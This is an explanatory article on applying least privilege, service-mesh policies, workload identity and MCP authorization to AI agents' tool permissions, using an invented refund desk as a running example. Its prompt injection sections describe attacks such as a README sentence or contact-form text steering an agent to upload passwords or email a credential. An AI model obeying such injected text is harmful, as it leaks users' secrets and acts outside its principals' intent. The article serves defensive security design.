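# Least privilege between microservices as a model for AI agents' tool permissions

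## Least privilege, microservices and tool-using agents

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or person should hold only the permissions the job requires. A program that prints invoices has to read orders but not delete them, so an administrator who follows the rule gives it only read access. The rule limits what intruders can do once they are in, though it does not keep them out. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything an attacker or a malfunction can reach through one compromised part.

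Many applications that apply least privilege today consist of microservices, which are small, separately deployed programs that each do one job and communicate with the others over a network. Engineers now propose to apply it in the same way to AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. Tools resemble microservices in that both take a request in a set format and return a result. But the callers differ, because a microservice runs fixed code and sends predictable requests, while an agent composes its requests as it goes, from text that other people may have written.

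### Two principles from 1975

The standard wording of the least privilege rule comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the tutorial grew out of a shorter list that Saltzer had drawn from experience with Multics, an early multi-user computer system. The tutorial sets out eight principles, and the comparison between services and agents relies mostly on two of them, least privilege and complete mediation.

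Under least privilege, every program and every user works with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so it is useful even where nobody is attacking. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can affect one another, and it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk can also print the full passenger list for the flights that clerk handles. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it goes to a manager of the right rank.

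Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authorization. Without these checks, the system can't reliably enforce least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder note that complete mediation requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and that a designer who stores the result of a check to save time must update it whenever permissions change. In current systems, the check happens at an enforcement point, which is software outside the service or model that compares each request with a policy before the request takes effect. A policy is a machine-checked rule about which caller may do what to which resource, and under which conditions.

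Under a third principle from the same list, fail-safe defaults, the system denies any request that the policy doesn't explicitly allow. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate request fails and somebody complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed for years.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought of the principles more as warnings than as absolute rules. Fixed permissions are fairly easy to design for, but they called it "a severe complication" when permissions change while programs run, at the request of those programs. This difficulty is still relevant to agents, because an agent's task, and so the permissions it needs, can change with the user's next sentence.

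### From one program to many services

*Microservices* (Lewis and Fowler, 2014) describes an older style of application, the monolith, in which a single program handles everything on the server. All the logic for a request runs in one process, and the parts of the program call one another as functions in memory, which is simple and fast. But developers grew tired of monoliths because changing one small part means rebuilding and redeploying the whole program, the boundaries between parts tend to erode, and adding capacity for one part means running more copies of everything.

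The microservice style divides an application by business function into services such as orders, payments and shipping. Each service runs in its own process, and a team can deploy it without touching the others. Parts that used to call each other as functions in memory now send messages, often over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Lewis and Fowler were not writing about security, but they mention two results that matter for it. Interfaces become explicit, because a caller can use only what a service offers remotely. Designers also make the interfaces coarser, with fewer and larger operations, because remote calls are slower than calls in memory.

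In *Security Strategies for Microservices-based Application Systems*, draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, Chandramouli (2019) writes that each service should have a single function. Before building anything, its developers should write down the interface and review it with the developers of the calling programs. That document then serves as a contract. Dividing an application into microservices also increases its exposure to attack, because every transaction involves messages across a network and the many services together present a large attack surface.

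In the monolith, the order code calls the payment code and nothing checks the call, because both belong to one program with one set of permissions. They share what *Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures* (2026) calls a common "trust boundary". After the split, the payment service receives a message over the network and has to establish who sent it. If it accepts whatever arrives from inside the company's cluster of machines, an intruder who controls any service there can send it instructions. *Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) describes how an attacker uses a compromised service as a pivot to move on to others, and how the trust that operators often extend to internal traffic makes the problem worse.

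Splitting a program into services creates a security problem, but it also gives engineers boundaries at which they can restrict access. An intruder in a monolith has all of the program's permissions, which may well include access to the customer database and the payment account. Splitting the program limits an intruder to one service's permissions only if each service has been given its own identity and its own short list of allowed calls.

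### One turn of an agent's loop

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, define agentic computing as AI models that act on computer systems for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. The loop itself is ordinary software, and one pass through it goes like this:

1. The software assembles a prompt, the text that the model will process. It contains general instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool: a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and the fields that a call has to fill in.
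2. The model generates output. This is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and supplies values for its fields.
3. If the output is a tool call, the software reads it and carries out the operation.
4. The software adds the result to the prompt as text and runs the model again on the longer prompt.

The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows a real pass through the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user has asked for a diagram in a project's README file. The model outputs a call to a tool named `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command and appends the file's contents to the prompt, and the model continues from there. A single user request can lead to hundreds of such calls.

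Step 3 matters most for complete mediation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that "the model never runs anything on its own". Every effect on the world passes through conventional software, which can block it. Anthropic tells developers to treat the arrangement like any other typed interface, except that the caller is a language model that picks the function based on the conversation.

Every tool call passes through a checkpoint, but the person relying on that checkpoint does not always control it. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and one that executes code, on its own servers, and the developer's program usually learns of a call only after it has finished. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment. But users can also attach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, and Bolin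 notes that those tools lie outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

Tools also differ in how much a call reveals about what it will do. One tool in Bolin's example returns a weather forecast for a given latitude and longitude. A call to it is typed, meaning that each field must have a declared form, such as a number or one value from a fixed list. The shell tool's fields have declared forms too, but one of them holds a command, which can do nearly anything the computer can do. A policy that permits "the shell tool" may therefore allow very little or almost everything, depending on what else restricts the tool.

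### Prompt injection

The danger arises in step 4 of the loop, when tool results enter the prompt as text alongside the instructions. If the README file in Bolin's example had contained a sentence telling the reader to upload the project's passwords, that sentence would have entered the model's input along with the user's request, and the model might have followed it. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone places text in material that an agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker only has to write something the agent will read, and needs no access to the agent or its machine.

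Codex labels each part of the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the model can get this weighting wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the available separation between trusted and untrusted instructions as probabilistic at best.

Christodorescu and colleagues also explain why developers cannot simply stop agents from changing their tasks in response to what they read. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The page mentions that the issue depends on another one, so the agent summarises both. The user is pleased, but the agent changed its task because of something it read on a web page, and a malicious instruction works by the same mechanism. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish welcome changes from harmful ones by where the text came from and how far it changed the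 task. The need to follow outside text is even clearer with tool descriptions, because an agent cannot use a tool without following its description.

The closest parallel to tool-using agents in older software is a program that loads new code while it runs, as a web browser does with a page's scripts. Browsers limit the risk by tracking which site each script came from and restricting it accordingly. Agents mostly lack both safeguards, which is a reason to look for protection outside the model.

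### The proposal and its four conditions

In January 2024, *MicroAgents*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog, suggested microservices architecture as inspiration for agent design. By 2026 the idea had become security advice. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* (2026) tells developers to "design agents like microservices". It warns against the "everything agent", a single agent with many tools, broad permissions and a vague job. It recommends building several agents instead, each with isolated permissions, a clear interface and a narrow responsibility, and coordinating them to get complex behaviour. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from the user's, and be able to do only what someone has explicitly allowed.

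Microsoft emphasizes this because training can make a model safer but cannot guarantee what it does, whereas the developers of an application fully control which actions it permits. That seems broadly right. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly point out that if a guard refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests, an attacker can still look for the other one per cent. A fixed rule in ordinary code has no such failure rate, though the rule itself can be wrong.

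The advice rests on an argument that Microsoft does not write out in full. It goes roughly as follows. Suppose that:

1. **Separate parts.** The system consists of parts that do not share credentials (the secrets or signed tokens that prove identity or carry permissions), memory or other means of control, so that taking over one does not amount to taking over another.
2. **Knowable needs.** Someone can work out in advance which permissions each part requires.
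3. **Readable requests.** A checker can tell from a request whether the policy allows it.
4. **Limits that add up.** The limits on the individual parts together amount to a limit on the whole system.

Then scoping permissions contains the damage from one compromised part.

Even if all four conditions hold, an intruder can still misuse any access the compromised part legitimately has. "Contains" here means only that the damage doesn't extend beyond what that access allows.

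The other three conditions depend on having separate parts, because limiting one service's permissions does little good if its password also gives access to another service. The condition of knowable needs is easy to overlook in conventional software, where a developer can read the code and see what it calls. With an agent, there is no such code to read before the task arrives, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, and the task may be a single vague sentence.

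The assumption that a checker can judge a request from its contents fails less visibly. The checker usually has little information beyond the request itself. If a harmful request looks the same as a proper one, the checker will pass both, and the log will show that both complied with policy.

Limits that add up may be the least obvious of the four, because a system can be poorly confined even when each of its parts is well confined. *eMicro* (2026) describes "multi-hop attacks" on microservices, in which an attacker combines individually valid requests to do something the designers never intended. Saltzer and Schroeder raised an early version of this worry when they asked how to find out whether a certain O'Hara could get at a certain file. Besides looking up O'Hara's permissions for the file, one has to check whether O'Hara can change those permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who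 may change them, and so on.

Each of the four conditions can be partly met, and containment will then be partial to a similar degree. For example, a system's parts may be mostly separate, or its needs may be knowable for nine tasks in ten. The discussion below tests each condition in turn, for services and for agents, against experiments, measurements and documented incidents.

### A refund desk, built twice

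An invented example will run alongside the evidence. An online shop has a refund desk. A customer who wants money back fills in a contact form, which creates a ticket. The desk reads the ticket, looks up the order, pays a refund if the shop's rules allow one, and writes to the customer. It needs four operations:

| Operation | What the caller supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | a ticket number | the customer's message, as free text |
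| `get_order` | an order number | the items, the price paid, the delivery date and the customer's email address |
| `issue_refund` | an order number and an amount | a confirmation |
| `send_email` | an address, a subject and a message | a confirmation |

The shop first builds the desk as five services. Four provide one operation each, and the fifth, the refund service, runs fixed code that calls them in an order its programmers chose. The shop then builds the desk again as an agent. The same four operations become the agent's tools, and a language model running in a loop, with the shop's refund rules in its instructions, replaces the refund service. In both versions, whoever fills in the form writes the text of the ticket.

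## How microservices confine each service

Engineers confine a microservice with three mechanisms that people often confuse. Isolation prevents each service's process from accessing the memory and files of the others. Authentication establishes which service sent a request. Authorization determines whether that service may perform the requested action.

The refund desk needs isolation, authentication and authorization. Its four single-operation services handle tickets, orders, payments and email. Isolation stops an intruder in the ticket service from reading the payment service's memory, but even a perfectly isolated ticket service can send the payment service a refund request. If the payment service authenticates its callers but has no authorization rules, it will identify the ticket service correctly and still pay the refund. If it has authorization rules but no authentication, the ticket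 service can get the refund paid by identifying itself as the refund service.

Operators usually isolate each service by running it in a container, which packages a program with its own files and limits what the program can see of the machine. *Attribute-based Access Control for Microservices-based Applications Using a Service Mesh* (Chandramouli, Butcher and Chetal, 2021), a NIST guide, recommends that containers run without administrator rights and that their file systems be read-only unless the program has to write to disk. Authentication and authorization take place on the network between the containers, and in large applications a service mesh often handles both.

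### A proxy beside each service

A service mesh is software that manages communication between services, including identity, encryption and access rules. *Building Secure Microservices-based Applications Using Service-Mesh Architecture* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2020) lists four places to put the mesh's code: inside each service, in a library that each service loads, in a proxy beside each running copy of a service, or in one proxy for everything on a machine. A proxy is a program that receives network traffic for another program and passes it on. Chandramouli and Butcher choose one proxy per running copy, known as a sidecar.

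A sidecar handles only network traffic, so it works with a service written in any language, and the service's programmers don't need to know it is there. If the security code is inside the services instead, each service gets security updates only when it is released, and any library has to be written for every language the application uses. If several services share a proxy, one of them may be able to use it to gain another's privileges.

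The sidecars do the checking, and a separate control plane holds the policies, issues certificates and sends each sidecar its configuration. A security team can therefore change a rule for the whole application without restarting any service. But every sidecar is another program to run and another that can be attacked. Chandramouli and Butcher consider a mesh economical for applications with hundreds or thousands of services, so the refund desk would not justify one unless the rest of the shop used it too.

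### How a service gets its identity

Before a service can prove who it is, something has to give it a proof to show. A password would only move the problem, because someone would have to store the password and deliver it to the right program. SPIFFE, an open standard for service identity, avoids this by relying on facts that the machine can observe about a running program. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, a program that implements the standard, does it:

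1. An operator registers the service in advance. The entry links an identity to properties that the program must have, such as the user account it runs under. In an example from SPIFFE's *Working with SVIDs*, the identity is `spiffe://prod.acme.com/billing/api`.
2. A helper program on each machine proves the machine's identity to a central server. On a rented cloud machine it can present a document from the cloud provider, which the server then checks with the provider.
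3. The server sends the helper the entries for services that may run on that machine, and signs a certificate for each.
4. When the service starts, it asks the helper for its identity and presents no secret. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, looks up that process's properties, and returns the certificate whose entry matches them.

The certificate contains the service's name and a public key, and the service holds the matching private key. To use the certificate, the service has to prove that it holds the private key, so somebody who copies the certificate off the network can't impersonate the service. Some systems instead use signed tokens, which a service attaches to its requests. SPIFFE advises against tokens where certificates are possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can send it again.

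These certificates expire quickly. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend a lifetime of hours, so that an attacker who steals one has to steal each replacement to keep access. Chandramouli and colleagues contrast this with ordinary website certificates, which last several months.

Short certificate lifetimes help less against an intruder who stays inside the service. If an attacker exploits a bug to run instructions in the login service's own process, that process still has the same user account and the same place on the machine, so the helper will give it a fresh certificate whenever it requests one. The hijacked service still passes authentication, which checks only which service is calling.

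An attacker who takes over the whole machine can do more harm, because the helper holds certificates for every service there. The server still limits the damage to identities by sending each helper only the entries for its own machine.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the refund service wants to pay back 40 dollars on an order. Its code sends an ordinary HTTP request, `POST /refunds`, to the payment service. HTTP requests begin with a method, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting something, and a path that names what the caller wants. In Istio, a widely used service mesh, the request then travels as follows, according to Istio's *Security*:

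1. The mesh diverts the outgoing request to the refund service's sidecar.
2. That sidecar contacts the payment service's sidecar, and the two set up a connection with mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption protocol behind web addresses that start with "https". A browser normally checks the website's certificate and presents none of its own, whereas in mutual TLS both sides present one.
3. The refund service's sidecar checks that the identity on the other end has the right to run the payment service. If so, it sends the request over the encrypted connection.
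4. The payment service's sidecar compares the request with its policy. If the policy allows the request, the sidecar forwards it to the payment service. Otherwise it refuses, and the payment service's code never sees the request.

The check in step 3 protects the caller. Istio's documentation gives the example of an attacker who has a valid certificate for a company's test team, sets up a fake data store and diverts traffic to it. The test team isn't authorized to run the data store, so the calling sidecar ends the connection before sending any data.

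The authorization check happens at the receiving end, which matters because an intruder in the ticket service may be able to bypass that service's own sidecar. Istio's *Security Model* guarantees that all incoming TCP traffic (TCP carries most network connections, including HTTP) goes through a service's sidecar, but it makes no such guarantee for outgoing traffic. Bypassing the sidecar doesn't help the intruder much against the payment service, whose sidecar still receives either the ticket service's identity or none at all.

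Restricting a service's outbound traffic helps much more when an intruder tries to send stolen data out of the application, because an attacker's server on the internet has no sidecar to reject the data. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend that operators disable access to outside services by default, allow only named destinations, and send that traffic through a dedicated exit proxy.

### What a policy contains

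A policy for the receiving sidecar should have at least five elements, according to Chandramouli and colleagues. For the payment service they might look like this:

| Element | What it specifies | The refund desk's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | whether the rule allows or denies | allow |
| Target | the service under protection | the payment service |
| Sources | the callers that the rule covers | the refund service |
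| Operations | the methods and paths, or the ports | `POST /refunds` |
| Conditions | other facts about the request that must hold | the request comes from the shop's own network addresses |

The policy does not list the ticket service among the sources, so an attacker who breaks into it does not gain the power to issue refunds. The ticket service is probably the part of the desk most exposed to strangers, since it handles whatever they type into the contact form. An attacker who breaks into the refund service, however, could reach all four of the other services, because the refund service legitimately calls them.

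Deny rules are useful for exceptions, such as when every service in a group except one may call the order service. Istio evaluates deny rules before allow rules, so a broad allow rule can't override a deny rule.

Conditions can also depend on the identity of the user for whom the service is acting. In an example from Chandramouli and colleagues, a front-end service may read paths beginning with `/info` on a back-end service and post to `/data`, but only if the request carries a token showing that the user signed in through Google. The back end can then check both which program is calling and that a real user is behind the call.

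The way services pass along a user's identity affects how far it can be trusted. *Authentication and Authorization in Microservice-Based Systems* (Barabanov and Makrushin, 2020) describes applications in which each service writes the user's details into its outgoing requests. A compromised service can then insert any user's details. In a safer design, a trusted issuer signs the details once, when the request enters the application, and the services pass the signed record along. A compromised service can still misuse the records it receives, but it can't forge new ones.

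Chandramouli and colleagues want policies to follow least privilege. As a fallback, they recommend a default policy that rejects unauthenticated requests, requires service and user credentials on every request, and blocks calls between groups of services unless a rule explicitly permits them. This again follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but somewhat loosely, because services in the same group can still call one another until somebody writes narrower rules.

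Installing a mesh, even with a sidecar beside every service, does not put such a policy in place. In Istio, a service with no authorization policy accepts every request. It denies requests by default only after an operator gives it at least one rule that allows something. Sidecars also start in a permissive mode that accepts unencrypted requests, which carry no certificate and so no proof of who sent them. This mode lets a company adopt the mesh gradually, but Istio's *Security Best Practices* acknowledges that it weakens security and recommends moving to strict mode where possible.

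### The login service

How much a policy confines a service also depends on what the checker can inspect. Mostafaei and Van Liempd illustrate this with a login service that looks up accounts by calling `POST /users/user-by-username` on a user management service. The user management service also offers `POST /users/create-user`, which the login service never needs.

The simplest network rules work with addresses, which identify a machine or container on the network, and port numbers, which identify a program listening there. Such a rule can allow the login service to connect only to the user management service on port 8080. But requests to look up a user and to create one go to the same address and port. The method and path that distinguish them are inside the message, which this kind of rule doesn't examine, so a rule that lets the login service look up a user also lets it create one.

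Mostafaei and Van Liempd therefore write a policy that also covers the contents of the request. The policy allows only the login service to call the user management service, and only with a POST request to the path `/api/v1/users/user-by-username` on port 8080. The mesh refuses any other request from the login service because nothing allows it.

Now suppose an attacker takes over the login service. The two rules give the attacker different powers:

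| Request from the compromised login service | Rule on addresses and ports | Rule on method and path |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a user who is signing in | allowed | allowed |
| Look up any other user by name | allowed | allowed |
| Create a new account | allowed | refused |
| Call a service outside its permissions | refused | refused |

The third row is the reason for the finer rule, which stops an attacker from creating an account. Such an account would look like any other and would let the attacker back in after the company had repaired the login service.

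The second row shows what neither rule prevents. In Mostafaei and Van Liempd's system, a rule can test a request's path, method, host name and headers (labelled fields at the start of the request), but not its body, where a POST request usually puts its data. So the attacker can go through a list of usernames and collect the account records one by one while complying with the policy on every request.

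Chandramouli and Butcher accept a similar limit. They write that some fine-grained authorization may have to stay in the service, because only the service has the full business logic. In the refund desk, the sidecar can establish that a request is for a refund and comes from the refund service, but the payment service's own code has to determine whether 40 dollars is the right amount for that order.

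A method-and-path rule is also only as narrow as its path pattern. In one of Mostafaei and Van Liempd's test policies, the application's gateway may send DELETE requests to any path beginning with `/api/v1/users/`. If the login rule had used the same pattern with POST, it would also have allowed `create-user`, though the policy would still have looked restrictive to someone skimming it.

Finer rules would add little if every service had only one operation. The refund desk's payment service, for example, offers just `issue_refund`, so permission to connect to it allows only that operation. But real services tend to offer several operations through one address, as in the login example, and the more they offer, the more useful the finer check is.

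### What the finer check costs

A proxy has to parse a request, turning a stream of bytes into separate fields, before it can read the method and path. The receiving service then parses the request again. Mostafaei and Van Liempd measured the overhead of checking requests in Cilium, a service mesh that checks addresses and ports inside the Linux kernel and sends traffic through a proxy when a rule concerns HTTP. They found that HTTP checking added about three times as much latency and processor use as address-and-port checking. Parsing accounted for 62 to 77 per cent of the added latency and more than 60 per cent of the added processor use.

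It is unclear whether the threefold figure refers to the overhead, which is the delay that checking adds, or to the total request time, which would mean a much larger slowdown. Mostafaei and Van Liempd's table applies it to the overhead, but their text applies it to the total. An earlier measurement fits the table better. In *Dissecting Service Mesh Overheads*, Zhu, She and colleagues (2022) attached a sidecar to a simple test server and sent it 30,000 small messages a second. The sidecar added about 39 microseconds of latency when it only relayed the messages and about 167 when it parsed them as HTTP, a little over four times as much. Its processor use tripled.

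A delay of about a tenth of a millisecond is small, but it applies to every call, and one click by a user can set off a long chain of calls. Zhu and colleagues also tested two benchmark applications, with 11 and 17 services. When the sidecars parsed every message, latency rose by up to 185 per cent and processor use by up to 92 per cent. They suggest that many services could use simple relaying, with parsing only where operators need the extra control. This is sensible, but it leaves the services without parsing in the same position as the login service under the coarse rule.

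This objection to fine-grained checking mostly doesn't apply to agents, because a language model takes far longer to write a tool call than a proxy takes to parse one.

Mostafaei and Van Liempd's own remedy, Meshlib, is a library inside the receiving service that checks each request after the service itself has parsed it. They tested it on TrainTicket, a benchmark application for booking rail journeys, with 126 policies across 37 services. Each policy limited one calling service to the operations it needed on one other service. Meshlib had the lowest latency of the four meshes compared, which included Istio and unmodified Cilium.

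The test ran on a single eight-core machine, and TrainTicket's databases became a bottleneck at about 100 requests a second, so the absolute numbers may not apply to a large deployment. The experiments measured only speed and resource use and did not include any attacks. The case for the finer login rule rests on how the rule matches requests, which is fairly strong evidence.

### What the template presupposes

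The login rule works because the login service runs fixed code. Its programmers decided in advance that it would look up users and never create them, so an operator can list the calls it makes and refuse all others without losing any function. Refused calls can also reveal problems. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend that sidecars log every request, and an attempt by the login service to create a user is strong evidence of a break-in or a serious bug, because the service never needs to create one.

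The rule also depends on a declared interface that separates the operations. The user management service uses different paths for looking up a user and creating one, so a proxy can distinguish them by path alone. Its developers could have offered a single path, `/users`, and had callers name the operation in the request body. The service would have worked just as well, but the finer rule would have restricted callers no more than the coarse one. The shell tool in Codex has an interface like the single-path version.

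Finally, the service must not be able to alter or avoid the checker. Chandramouli and colleagues set three requirements for the checking code: every request must pass through it, nobody may tamper with it, and somebody must have tested that it works correctly. They argue that sidecars meet these requirements because each one runs as a separate program from its service and intercepts all of the service's traffic. Istio's documentation is more cautious. Besides the gap in outgoing traffic, an older version of its best-practice guide warns of a "minimal security boundary" between an application and its sidecar. An operator who wants to limit what a compromised service sends should therefore put the deciding check somewhere the intruder does not control, rather than rely on that service's own sidecar.

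Meshlib weakens the separation further by moving the checker into the application. Zhu and colleagues had warned that a malicious application could bypass a checker in its own process, and Mostafaei and Van Liempd acknowledge that this applies to Meshlib. The weakness is limited because the library protects the service that contains it against requests from other services. An intruder in the login service who wants to create an account still has to pass a check inside the user management service, and Cilium still enforces identities, addresses and ports from the kernel, outside both programs.

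## Giving agents identities, tool lists and tokens

When the shop replaces its refund service with an agent, the payment service can keep its old policy. The agent's loop is an ordinary program, so SPIRE can issue it a certificate, and the payment service's sidecar can accept refund requests made with that certificate and refuse all others. The tools are the same four services, each in its own container. Much of the microservice template therefore carries over, and several projects from 2026 adapt the rest. These projects largely meet the first condition, that the parts be separate, but the output of every tool still ends up in one prompt.

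### An identity for each agent

The easiest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to let it log in as its user. Microsoft advises against this because the logs then can't show whether the user acted, the agent acted for the user, or the agent acted by itself. Users also tend to have far more permissions than an agent's job requires. An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions, and an administrator can shut it off without locking anyone else out.

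In separate guidance on agent access, Microsoft recommends that each agent also have a named human owner and a written purpose. An agent should usually keep the same identity across tasks, while any extra permissions should last only as long as the workflow that needs them. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that instead issues a new certificate each time an agent starts. Each running copy serves one user and one task, so a certificate in the logs can be traced to a particular conversation.

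With either approach, the certificate identifies the program that runs the loop. Prompt injection doesn't change that program, so a hijacked refund agent keeps its certificate, like the hijacked login service. But to hijack the agent, the attacker may only have had to fill in the contact form.

### A gateway in front of the tools

The rule that confined the login service matched the path of each request. A server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) typically receives every call at one path, such as `/mcp`, and reads the tool's name from the message. A method-and-path rule would allow all of that server's tools or none of them, so the checker has to parse MCP messages to tell the tools apart.

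The developers of Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run containers across groups of machines, propose such a checker in *Tool Authorization in Agentic Networking*. Their gateway refuses any tool call that no rule allows. In their example, a server called `mcp-server1` offers the tools `add` and `subtract`, and two agents run under the accounts `sa1` and `sa2`. One rule lets `sa1` call both tools. The rule for `sa2` allows the method `tools/call` only for `subtract`, so the gateway refuses any call from `sa2` to `add`.

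This rule has four of the five elements that Chandramouli and colleagues list for service policies, with a tool name in place of a path. It has no conditions, so `sa2` may subtract any number from any other. The proposal is provisional, and its developers warn against using the prototype in production. By default, an agent may still ask a server for its full list of tools, so descriptions of forbidden tools can enter the agent's prompt.

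The July 2026 version of MCP makes tool calls easier for a gateway to check. *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* (Dash, 2026) shows a call whose HTTP headers name the method and the tool, so a proxy can read both without parsing the message body. The server has to reject any call whose headers and body don't match, because otherwise the gateway could approve one tool while the server runs another.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a gateway that can also check arguments and, like a well-configured service mesh, denies by default. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example much like the shop's refund tool, written in Cedar, a language for access rules. The rule is meant to let only a user called John issue refunds, and only of 500 dollars or less. The published version tests for an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly 500 dollars. The error is harmless, but it shows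 that a rule can differ from the requirement behind it even in a two-line example.

Besides the caller's identity, the only context available to a standard gateway rule is the tool's typed input, according to AWS's *policy schema constraints*. A newer kind of rule can also check earlier calls. In an AWS example, an agent may transfer money only to an account that it looked up within the past hour. This would block a transfer to a made-up account number, but an attacker who controls the model could have it look up the account first, if the lookup tool allows that.

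According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS's gateway runs outside the agent's code, so it works the same way however a developer has built the agent. Not every system has this separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four open-source assistants: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four enforce their file access limits at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code may be able to switch the limits off.

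A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. If an agent with a shell tool can open its own network connections, the operator has to block every route out of the agent's container except the one through the gateway. Istio's developers acknowledge that outgoing traffic can bypass sidecars in the same way.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

If the shop put the payment service's password into the agent's instructions so that the model could fill it in, an injected sentence might get the model to copy the password into an email. The attacker could then use the password without going through the agent or its gateway until somebody changed it.

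Agyn's design keeps such secrets out of the model's reach. When a user sends a message, the platform does the following:

1. It fetches the secrets that the agent's tools need, requests a new network identity for the agent, and starts a group of containers.
2. The program that runs the loop gets one container, and each MCP server gets another. Each container has its own files and processes, and the containers share only a local network connection.
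3. The platform puts each secret only into the container that uses it. The payment password would go to the payment tool's container and never to the agent's.
4. When the agent contacts one of the platform's services, its certificate establishes who is calling, and a policy allows only the services on its list.
5. After five idle minutes, by default, the platform stops the containers and deletes the network identity. The agent's files and the conversation history remain for the next message.

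In the shop's case, the model would write `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount, and the tool's container would add the password. Even a shell command in the agent's container couldn't print the password, because it isn't stored there. Benkovich and Valkov contrast this with kagent, another platform, which stores credentials for the model provider as environment variables alongside the agent.

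They conclude that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach services without permission. The design supports this as long as no tool includes its own credential in its output. But they report no attacks on the platform, and their evaluation is a table comparing its features with those of four other platforms.

Hiding a credential from the agent prevents theft, but the agent can still use it. The payment tool's container adds the password to every refund call that passes the checks, including calls an attacker has prompted. This is still safer than the attacker having the password, because the attacker has to work through the agent, one checked call at a time. How much damage the attacker can do then depends on the limits on each call.

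### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Agents also use tools that other companies run, where the agent's operator controls neither the container nor the policy. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how the two sides should deal with permissions. It builds on OAuth, the standard that lets one program use somebody's account at another without learning the password. OAuth divides permissions into scopes, which are labels such as `files:read`. A typical exchange goes like this:

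1. The agent's software sends the tool server a request without a token. The server refuses and names the scope that the request needs.
2. The software sends the user's browser to an authorization server, along with the scope and the address of the tool server.
3. The user approves, and the authorization server issues a token for that tool server.
4. The software attaches the token to every later request. The tool server has to check that the token is meant for it, and refuse any other.

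The check in step 4 prevents a token sent to one tool server from working at another. If an attacker takes over a calendar server and collects the tokens that agents send it, those tokens won't work at the email server. For the same reason, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a tool server to pass the agent's token on to another service. The tool server has to get a separate token to call that service.

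The protocol does less to keep an agent's permissions small over time. When an operation needs a scope that the token lacks, the agent's software should request a new token for the union of the old scopes and the new one. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some files and then to correct a typo in one of them:

- For the summary, the agent needs {`files:read`}.
- For the correction, it requests {`files:read`} ∪ {`files:write`} = {`files:read`, `files:write`}.
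- For the next summary, it still has both.

Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that long tasks need added privileges along the way, so the software keeps the earlier scopes. This is convenient, but an agent's permissions can grow over a session, and nothing in this procedure reduces them.

If an MCP server doesn't name a scope when it first refuses a request, the agent's software requests every scope that the server lists. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this by saying that a general-purpose agent rarely knows which scopes it needs, and that the user can decide on the consent screen. It also warns that a stolen token with every scope gives the thief access to unrelated data and high-risk tools. Least privilege in MCP therefore depends heavily on each server's developers listing few scopes and naming the right one.

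Least privilege depends on whether MCP servers use authorization at all, because the protocol makes it optional. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, which found that more than 40 per cent offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

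### Acting for a user

An agent often works for many people with different permissions. A post by the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, compares the agent to a lawyer in court. The lawyer has to prove who they are, whom they represent, and that the client has authorized them to act in this particular case.

*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for exchanging tokens, distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. Under impersonation, the agent receives the user's rights, and other services can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token records that it is acting for the user.

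Delegation lets a policy consider both the user and the agent. The software company Red Hat built a demonstration in which an agent's effective permissions are the intersection of the user's permissions and its own. It has five documents, one public and one each for Engineering, Finance, Admin and HR. A user named Bob has access to Finance and Admin. The agent `summarizer-tech` covers Finance and Engineering, and the agent `reviewer-ops` covers Engineering and Admin.

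| Who reads the documents | Departments | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | {Finance, Admin} | 3 |
| `summarizer-tech` for Bob | {Finance, Admin} ∩ {Finance, Engineering} = {Finance} | 2 |
| `reviewer-ops`, at the request of `summarizer-tech`, for Bob | {Finance} ∩ {Engineering, Admin} = ∅ | 1 |

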